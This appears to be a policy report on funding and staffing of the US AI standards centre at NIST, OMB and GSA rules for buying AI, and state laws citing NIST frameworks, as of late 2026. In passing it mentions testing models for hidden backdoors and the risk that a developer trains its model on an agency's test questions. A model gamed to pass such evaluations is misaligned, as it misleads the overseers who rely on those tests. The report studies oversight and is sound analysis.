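The increase would also create 34 positions, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Only one of the 34, "AI Standards Architect", has "standards" in its title. Salaries and benefits would take about $5 million of the $16 million in the first year, and much of the rest would go to contracts and equipment.

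Other laboratory programs would lose about $145 million, measured against a 2026 budget adjusted for inflation. That is $9 in cuts for each new dollar for CAISI. Quantum research would lose nearly a third of its money and biotechnology about 35 percent. NIST would also stop using federal money to publish research unless a statute specifically requires the publication or an agency approves it in advance. NIST's influence depends on its published technical work, so it would depend largely on how freely officials give that approval.

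Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. The House committee's bill, sent to the full House in May, keeps the manufacturing centres but makes almost the same laboratory cut the administration requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts laboratory funding $119 million below 2026 and $4 million below the administration's request. The same bill contains more than twice that amount in earmarks. Its text does not set a figure for CAISI, though Congress usually puts such details in an accompanying document, as it did for 2026.

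Senate appropriators published their draft on 12 November after a long delay (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary does not separate earmarks or mention CAISI. The draft would roughly maintain NIST's own budget if the total includes few earmarks, but would cut it substantially if the total includes many.

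A stopgap funding law expires on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as unsettled. Agencies under a stopgap are generally funded at the previous year's rate, so CAISI has probably received none of the requested increase.

Republican Jay Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised the limit in H.R. 9363 to $100 million a year, but would not have provided any money by itself. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have voted for the amendment, according to FedScoop.

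### Staff, pay and leadership

NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025. Szakal attributes the losses to voluntary departure programs, including early retirement and buyouts, and to cuts to probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires.

Positions in NIST's laboratory account have since fallen, from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in fiscal 2026. Core measurement work lost 120 positions, and cybersecurity and communications together lost 27. AI gained 12, for a total of 93. NIST planned for slightly more hours of work in 2026 than its laboratory staff had provided in 2025, which suggests some rehiring within the reduced number of positions.

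NIST's budget does not list CAISI's staff separately. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $11 million would pay for at most about 31 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. The 34 requested positions might therefore double the office's staff.

The new science and engineering jobs may be hard to fill. NIST budgeted salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for almost all of them. IFP assumed $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and expected senior researchers to need more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty". That could work for engineers who want government experience, but evaluation methods and committee relationships take years to build, and CAISI would lose some of both with each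 departure.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director of CAISI. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, took over NIST after the Senate confirmed him in May, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

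Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

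### Old buildings and delayed repairs

NIST broke ground on its campus in Boulder, Colorado, in 1951 and on its main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in 1961. In its budget submission, NIST acknowledges that both have "aging and deteriorating buildings and infrastructure". This matters more for a measurement laboratory than for an office, because precise experiments need steady temperatures, clean air, reliable power and very little vibration. Szakal's list of repairs for 2025 included new filters for the nanotechnology clean room and a temporary above-ground steam system for part of the Gaithersburg campus.

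The $128 million for buildings in 2026 was up from $87.8 million the year before. Recurring costs took about $57 million of it, leaving roughly $71 million for repairs and renovation. NIST planned to fix roofs, replace two chillers in Boulder and start renovating the plant that supplies the Gaithersburg campus with utilities.

The 2027 request would return to $87.8 million, and the House bill agrees. After $53.8 million in operating costs, NIST would have $33.9 million for six urgent projects:

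- $8.6 million for building controls in its most advanced laboratory complex
- $7.7 million for heating, ventilation and air conditioning
- $5.5 million for emergency repairs
- $5.5 million for lifts at two research buildings
- $4.0 million for roofs and waterproofing
- $2.6 million for fire alarms and other safety work

NIST says it would also work on its backlog of deferred maintenance "as funding allows". But the six projects use the whole $33.9 million, so NIST could reduce the backlog only if a project cost less than expected. It would delay lower-priority repairs and spread the more important ones over a longer period.

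None of this money would pay for a major new building. NIST has a separate budget line for construction and renovation projects above about $40 million, and Congress put nothing in it for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The administration requested nothing for 2027.

Old buildings hinder AI evaluation less than they hinder physics research, since much of the evaluation requires only computers and access to a model. The exception is laboratory work that tests whether an AI system's advice would help someone carry out a biological or chemical procedure.

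### CAISI and the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent to CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Including half of the modernization loan would raise CAISI's funding to nearly a fifth of that budget.

| Funding for CAISI or its equivalent | $ million a year |
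|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 |
| CAISI, 2026, with half of the loan | About 15 |
| Limit in H.R. 9363 | 20 |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | 26 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 27 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 80 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | 84 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 |

In absolute terms, even the full 2027 request would bring CAISI to only about a third of the British level. IFP also compares spending relative to each government's budget, and on that basis the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. The absolute comparison is a better guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country doing it.

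### What goes undone

NIST forecasts that, with the requested increase, CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish four in 2027 and five a year by 2029. Four reports would not cover one model from each leading American developer, let alone updated versions and Chinese models.

More money wouldn't necessarily produce more public reports. The Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its findings on the safety of AI systems. CAISI has continued to issue draft guidance. If officials are withholding finished evaluations, a larger staff would mainly benefit people in government who can read them.

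IFP, which interviewed members of evaluation organisations, says its limited version of CAISI, at $26 million, could test new American and foreign models for critical risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and hidden backdoors, and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would lack the capacity to get AI-specific incident response into industry standards, or to do much to help companies protect their AI technology from theft. CAISI's 2026 budget is well below $26 million, so it presumably has to choose among the core tests as well.

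The equipped version could run a fuller set of tests more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies. It would also help set up a centre through which banks, utilities and other critical companies could warn each other about AI-enabled attacks. IFP's total includes about $25 million for specialist staff to develop evaluations and standards, and $14 million for specialist staff to run evaluations and monitor the field. It also includes support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. The estimate is reasonably transparent, but it comes from an organisation arguing for a larger budget, and its staffing numbers are judgment calls in every category.

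IFP cites the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of the government being unprepared. The White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry, and the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access to the model weeks later. That shows poor preparation, but it's weaker evidence about CAISI's budget, because Anthropic controlled access to the model and a better-funded CAISI could not have ordered the company to share it with another agency.

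The effect on standards committees is harder to trace because NIST's count of nearly 570 staff in standards organisations dates from early 2023, before the departures, and its budget does not show which committee seats those people left empty. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to taking part in AI standards work. If 40 projects each took a tenth of one expert's time, NIST would need four full-time people, at about $1.4 million a year on IFP's figures. It would probably be harder to find four people who understand frontier models and are willing to spend years on committee drafts than to fund them.

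### Moving money within NIST

IFP argues that NIST could close much of the gap without waiting for Congress. It says managers can redirect about 70 percent of the laboratory account, which it puts at roughly $1.1 billion, a total that appears to include earmarks. NIST had $843.9 million for laboratory research in 2026, and 70 percent of that is about $590 million. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take $74 million, or about an eighth of the $590 million.

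Such a move is possible, but it would take money from other programs. The extra $74 million is more than NIST's whole AI budget and not far below the $88 million for cybersecurity and privacy, where companies already wait to have cryptographic products validated. If Congress accepts the 2027 cuts, the $74 million would have to come from a smaller budget.

Moving money within the AI program would be less disruptive for the rest of NIST. About $45 million of the AI budget goes to work outside CAISI, and IFP sees considerable overlap between that work and CAISI's. But some of that money presumably pays for the people who maintain the AI RMF and attend standards committees. Congress requires that work, so moving too much of the money could leave NIST short of staff for its legal duties.

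NIST could also draw on smaller sources of money and staff. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff. These options would suit equipment purchases or a temporary surge in testing, but they are a poor basis for hiring permanent experts, who will want to know that their salaries will continue after the first year.

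### Private money and independence

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a non-profit NIST Foundation. The foundation could accept money from companies, philanthropies and others to support fellowships and joint projects at NIST, including at CAISI. Supporters introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one. IFP sees the foundation as an addition to public funding and accepts that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work.

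A foundation could offer fellowships more flexibly than the civil service can hire, which would help with CAISI's most obvious problem. It could also bring in people from universities and nonprofits who would not otherwise consider a government job.

The objection to donations is that the companies with the most money to give are the ones whose models CAISI tests. OpenAI has already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may sincerely want better testing, but a donation would be different from that request, because CAISI's managers might hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company that pays for their fellows, even if the company never mentioned the donation. The fellows might also hope to work for that company afterwards. CAISI already needs developers' consent to test models before release, so companies that donated could withdraw their money as well as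 their consent.

To reduce the problem, the foundation could refuse money from frontier developers, or pool their donations and use none of the money for evaluation work. Philanthropies could pay for the most sensitive fellowships, although some also have financial or personal ties to AI companies. Stricter rules would probably reduce how much money the foundation raises.

A compulsory fee would be safer than a gift, because a company could not stop paying when it disliked a result. The government already funds the Patent and Trademark Office this way, and under the House bill, fees are expected to cover the office's entire budget of about $5.2 billion. But people pay those fees because they want a patent or trademark, whereas a developer doesn't need CAISI's approval to release a model. A fee charged only to companies that volunteer for testing would give them a reason to stop volunteering,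 so Congress would have to charge every frontier developer, including those that don't agree to testing.

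## How federal purchasing makes NIST guidance binding

NIST has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, but some of its guidelines bind companies because the government puts them into contracts. Usually, NIST publishes a guideline, OMB tells federal agencies to follow it, and the agencies write it into contract clauses. Companies that want these contracts then have to comply.

Each step relies on a different kind of pressure. Congress orders NIST to publish certain guidance, though nobody has to use it at that point. Agencies follow OMB because it acts for the president and reviews their budgets, and an agency's inspector general can report failures to Congress. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, must include any clause the purchasing rules require. If a supplier breaks its promises, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or buy elsewhere next time. If the supplier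 lied about complying in order to get paid, the Justice Department can sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), uses the term "intermediate instruments" for documents that turn broad principles into procedures people can act on. OMB's instructions do this for NIST's work.

### How it works in cybersecurity

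Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the head of each agency is responsible for protecting its information and systems. OMB's Circular A-130 requires agencies to apply NIST's guidelines to systems outside national security, unless OMB says otherwise. A compulsory NIST standard also requires them to choose their protections from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Before a system goes into use, a senior official must accept the remaining risk by signing an "authorization to operate".

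Agencies have complied unevenly. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that inspectors general had found effective security programs at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal 2020. OMB can embarrass an agency that falls short, but cutting the agency's budget would probably make its security worse.

Contractors face stronger pressure. In 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a guideline for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, such as a second login step besides a password. A clause in defence contracts required suppliers to meet them by the end of 2017. At first companies mostly vouched for their own compliance, but from November 2020 many had to score it and file the result with the Pentagon.

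The Pentagon has since added outside checks through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. It began putting CMMC requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025 as part of a three-year phase-in, with wider use of outside certification scheduled from November 2026. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that the program would cover about 221,000 companies, including about 77,000 that would need outside certification. In a later rule, it put the total at about 338,000. The Pentagon's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) also tells contracting officers to use rewritten rules on information security and supply chains.

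The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how the penalties work. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the real score was −142. The company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act. The case depended on false claims for payment, so the Justice Department did not have to show that anyone had stolen data.

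Contracts can also hold companies to an old version of a guideline. NIST revised SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Pentagon told contractors to keep following the previous revision. Companies therefore know what they have to build, but NIST cannot update their obligations by itself. Such a delay would be more harmful for AI tests, which go out of date faster.

SP 800-171 suits enforcement through federal contracts because an assessor can check its requirements one at a time, which isn't true of the AI RMF. Many defence suppliers also have no other customer comparable in size to the federal government, unlike the leading AI developers.

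### What OMB's AI memoranda take from NIST

OMB has issued five main memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI since 2024. None of them makes the AI RMF compulsory.

The first was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. It "encouraged" agencies to draw on the AI RMF and other sources for additional practices, "as appropriate", but did not require them to. The memorandum did set its own requirements for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the impact, test the system in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation, monitor the results, train operators, provide human oversight and inform the public. If the AI affected people's rights, they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected groups and offer human review of decisions.

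President Biden's 2023 order on AI described practices like these as derived partly from the AI RMF. Some of NIST's ideas therefore became binding on agencies, but only after OMB rewrote them as specific requirements.

OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) extended this policy to purchasing. Agencies had to update their acquisition policies to reflect the responsibilities in M-24-10, so the AI RMF remained a suggestion in purchasing too.

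The Trump administration replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, does not mention NIST at all. It applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Examples include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets government benefits. For these uses, agencies must do seven things:

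- Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
- Complete an impact assessment, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review it.
- Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
- Train and assess the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
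- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

This list keeps much of the 2024 one but drops the separate duties to notify the public and to consider opt-outs. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. An agency that cannot comply must safely stop using the AI for that purpose.

The purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, doesn't mention NIST either. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. Contracts must, where applicable:

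- settle who owns the intellectual property, and bar the supplier from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent
- protect privacy and make it affordable to switch suppliers
- ensure compliance with the seven practices for high-impact AI
- let the agency test and monitor the system regularly, with the access and time it needs

When an agency runs its own tests, it must use data that the supplier can't see. Otherwise, a developer could train its model on the test questions. The agency may instead let the supplier run the tests, but it must watch closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

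On 11 December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It carries out a presidential order against "woke AI", under which the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The memo, which doesn't mention NIST, requires suppliers to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers.

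| Memorandum | How it refers to NIST | Order or suggestion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, March 2024 | Agencies "encouraged" to draw on the AI RMF | Suggestion | Replaced April 2025 |
| M-24-18, September 2024 | Ties purchasing policies to M-24-10 | Suggestion, through M-24-10 | Replaced April 2025 |
| M-25-21, April 2025 | No mention | Neither | In force |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | No mention | Neither | In force |
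| M-26-04, December 2025 | No mention | Neither | Expires December 2027 unless OMB extends it |

OMB has not told agencies to write NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) into contracts. A supplier could lose a sale because its product does not allow the agency to meet the seven practices, but it would not lose one for ignoring the AI RMF unless the agency had chosen to include the framework in that contract.

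OMB's list of requirements covers much of the same ground as NIST's framework and is easier to enforce, but it requires testing without defining an adequate test. Each agency has to decide what counts as adequate, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The evaluation guidelines that the AI Action Plan requested from NIST could help, but OMB would still have to tell agencies to use them.

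### The route through security rules

NIST guidance does bind AI suppliers on security. OMB requires an authorization to operate for any AI system that is an information system operated by or for an agency. The reviewing official applies the same security rules as for other software, including the controls in NIST's SP 800-53. A company that hosts a chatbot for an agency may therefore have to meet detailed NIST requirements on access and logging, even though it can ignore NIST's advice on AI risk.

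More AI guidance could become binding this way. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays", which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to uses such as generative AI and AI agents. Agencies could require those controls through their existing authorization process, without waiting for a new AI memorandum. In its defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI the Pentagon buys. The framework is supposed to build on existing programs such as CMMC.

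These measures mostly protect systems and data from attackers. They would make it harder to steal or tamper with a model, but would not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

### New contract clauses in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, has written the most important AI clause so far. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, call it the first acquisition regulation clause specifically about AI systems.

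GSA published a first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to include the clause whenever they bought "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The draft also defined American AI systems by reference to M-25-22, a small example of how an OMB memorandum can shape contract terms. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It concentrated on LLMs that process government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

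The technology industry still had objections to the revised GSA AI clause. Critics including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia complained about the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before it formally changes them. The clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which there was no date. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a 6 November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that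 many agencies buy from.

These are the parts of the clause that matter most for how a model behaves:

- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the LLM to prioritise accuracy and objectivity in factual answers.
- Within seven days, the contractor must report any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance.
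- The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".
- The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time.

The clause also protects government data and gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation. It takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The only NIST document the alert mentions is SP 800-53, which the clause uses to help define open-source components. That citation doesn't require anyone to follow NIST's approach to managing AI risk.

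The government's right to run assessments may prove more useful for NIST. An agency could assess a model with a CAISI test and suspend the model if it did badly, without GSA changing the clause. But the clause does not require agencies to run tests, and many agencies would not know how.

GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" from the final version. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, says the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". Contractors still have to provide related documents on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed testing for bias but worried that officials could reject a supplier by calling its content "ideological".

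The Pentagon has gone further in applying the same principles. On 20 October 2026 it sent its buyers template contract language for M-26-04 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the templates to its own purchases and their level of risk.

The government can write new AI requirements into contracts within a year when the White House wants them. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to treat the memo's requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract with a supplier that refuses to fix a violation. OMB could do the same for NIST guidance on dangerous capabilities, once NIST has guidance precise enough to put in a contract.

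### Exemptions, waivers and weak checks

The memoranda leave out some of the most sensitive government uses of AI. M-25-21 and M-25-22 do not cover AI in national security systems, which are used for military command, intelligence and similar work and are governed by separate policies. M-26-04 doesn't bind those systems either, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it where practicable. The seven practices required for a model that screens housing loan applications may therefore not apply to one that helps plan military operations.

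Elements of the intelligence community are also exempt from the seven practices for their other systems. Small, short pilot projects can skip the practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. M-25-22 also excludes ordinary commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use of AI after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB requires a report within 30 days, a yearly check on whether the waiver is still justified, and a public summary. No outside body has to approve the waiver, and the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so there is an obvious temptation to grant waivers too easily.

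Agencies also decide for themselves which uses count as high-impact. They must list their AI uses every year, and OMB also requests information on waivers in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The Defense Department, which has the most dangerous equipment, does not have to list individual uses, so the public will learn least about its AI.

Even a willing agency may have trouble applying the rules. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, found that AI guidance added to ordinary purchasing rules can be hard for agencies and suppliers to navigate. It was often unclear when in a purchase the agency should assess the risks. An agency that assesses them after awarding the contract has already lost much of its bargaining power.

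Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first complaint recalls the early years of SP 800-171, when the Pentagon relied largely on contractors' own assurances. OMB asks agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. A long contract could therefore run for some time under the old terms.

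### How far a clause reaches into model development

GSA's clause refers directly to how a contractor designs and trains a model, and under M-26-04 an agency can ask about training activities, content filters and red-teaming for bias. In practice, though, major developers already produce most of the documents that OMB requires. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

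Agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger product, which weakens their influence further. A reseller can pass on documents and add filters, but it can't retrain the model. OMB accepts that the information available will depend on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

GSA's clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, saying that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for protecting data, but it also means that a company can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and have no duties under the clause when a contractor runs that model for an agency.

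A developer that sells directly to the government can often comply without changing its main product, by offering agencies a separate version with different instructions, filters and data protections. Neither GSA's clause nor OMB's memoranda require a developer to test its commercial model for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing it. They also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

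### Is the government a big enough customer?

The government has little financial leverage over the largest AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a modest sum compared with those companies' commercial sales. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. A company that charges so little is presumably interested in future sales, influence or prestige, so losing a contract might still hurt it, but it would lose little money at first by walking away.

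Anthropic has shown that a frontier developer will sometimes refuse the government's terms on a point it cares about. In early 2026 it accepted a public break with the government rather than drop its limits on military uses of its models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA's first draft clause came out soon afterwards. In that dispute, however, the government wanted fewer restrictions on its use of AI, not more safety testing.

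Less expensive demands would probably succeed more often. Developers have good reason to accept data security audits, or to let an agency run a test, if that keeps them in a market where their rivals sell. Delaying a profitable model or retraining it to satisfy one customer is much more expensive. Smaller suppliers that depend on federal work are less able to refuse, but they mostly build on models trained by other companies.

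The government's terms may matter more if other buyers copy them. Banks and hospitals could adopt GSA's clause in their own contracts, and together they would be a much larger customer than the government alone. The clause would give them useful terms on data and notice of changes, but no test for dangerous capabilities.

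## State AI laws that cite NIST frameworks

State legislatures can set rules for companies that never sell to the government, and a few have written NIST's AI guidance, or technical standards in general, into those rules. The laws below cite them to give companies a defense, to support a presumption of reasonable care, to judge a risk program that companies must have, or to name a topic that a developer must cover in its published safety framework. None of these laws orders a company to follow the AI RMF.

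State AI laws have given NIST's guidance less legal force than they first seemed to. Colorado's law gave the guidance the largest role, but the state repealed the law before it took effect.

| Law | What it cites | What the citation does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | Helps protect a company that finds its own violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
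| Colorado, SB 24-205 | AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Yardstick for a risk program, indirect support for a presumption, and condition of a defense | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No framework | None | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | National and international standards, without naming NIST | Topic for a developer's published framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
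| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |

### The defense in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits certain uses of AI and does not regulate AI risk in general. For example, a company may not deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that deliberately encourages suicide or crime. Worse results for one group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general enforces these rules, and private individuals cannot sue under them.

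A court may not hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through any of these routes:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the newest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework

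The Generative AI Profile is a 2024 companion to the AI RMF with about 200 suggested actions for generative AI. The condition about NIST applies only to internal reviews, so a company that finds a violation by red-teaming doesn't need to have followed any framework. Following NIST's guidance isn't enough to protect a company, because the company must also have discovered the violation.

This rule would work like an affirmative defense, though the Act does not use that term. The rule is fairly generous, since the company does not have to show that it fixed the problem.

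### What Colorado enacted and then repealed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The bill used NIST's framework for three legal purposes.

Companies using these systems would have needed a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act. The attorney general could have approved other frameworks. What was reasonable would also have depended on the company's size, the system's uses and the sensitivity of the data, so a small landlord could have done less than a national bank.

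The Act also included a rebuttable presumption. If a company using a high-risk system met all its duties, including having a risk program, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The AI RMF supported this presumption only indirectly, as a standard for judging the program. Texas presumes reasonable care for every defendant, whether or not it has followed a framework, but this may not matter much because most of the Texas prohibitions depend on intent rather than carelessness.

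Colorado's affirmative defense was stricter than the Texas rule. A company had to discover and cure the violation, and be "otherwise in compliance" with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The "and" may have been a drafting error, since lawmakers wrote "or" in the rule on risk programs. A company could instead comply with another framework that was strict enough. The company had the burden of proof, and neither the defense nor the presumption applied to claims under other laws.

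None of this ever took effect:

- **May 2024:** Governor Jared Polis signed the Act, which was due to start on 1 February 2026. It then drew what Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, calls "significant industry criticism".
- **Spring 2025:** Legislators introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) to amend the Act, but it did not become law.
- **28 August 2025:** Polis signed a bill that moved the start date to 30 June 2026 and left the duties largely intact, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024), a page the company later updated.
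- **27 April 2026:** A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit continued, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports.
- **14 May 2026:** Polis signed a replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 Act would not take effect.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST. Companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is adverse, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to provide a human review. Complying with the new Act is not a defense under any other law.

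The new Act's start date is not entirely certain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the Act can't start until those rules are ready, although its text doesn't make that a condition.

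Colorado dropped NIST's framework because it dropped the risk management duty that the framework helped companies meet. Companies need little guidance of that kind to send a notice within 30 days. Montana still requires risk management under its 2025 Right to Compute Act. Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure there must have a reasonable risk management policy that considers the AI RMF, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework.

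### Published safety frameworks in California and New York

California and New York regulate companies that build frontier models. New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the state's law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

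California and New York both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI help with biological weapons. In California, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to Plural Policy's summary of the bill. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating them.

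These verbs give developers a lot of discretion. A developer could probably comply with the bill by explaining that it considered the AI RMF, uses some of it and finds the rest unsuitable for catastrophic risks. The California Governor's Office (2025) made the duty sound stricter when it said companies must describe how they have "incorporated" standards.

It is also unclear whether the AI RMF is a "national standard". The framework is not a standard under ISO's definition, and New York's definitions do not include that term. A developer could still discuss the framework as a best practice, and most would have little reason to leave it out.

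The citation has more force when a developer makes a specific promise. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state can enforce a developer's written promise to run a particular NIST test before every release, but there is almost nothing to enforce if the developer writes only that it "takes account of NIST guidance". The penalty therefore also gives developers a reason to be vague.

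California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets developers redact the text they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full information for five years. New York has the same rule.

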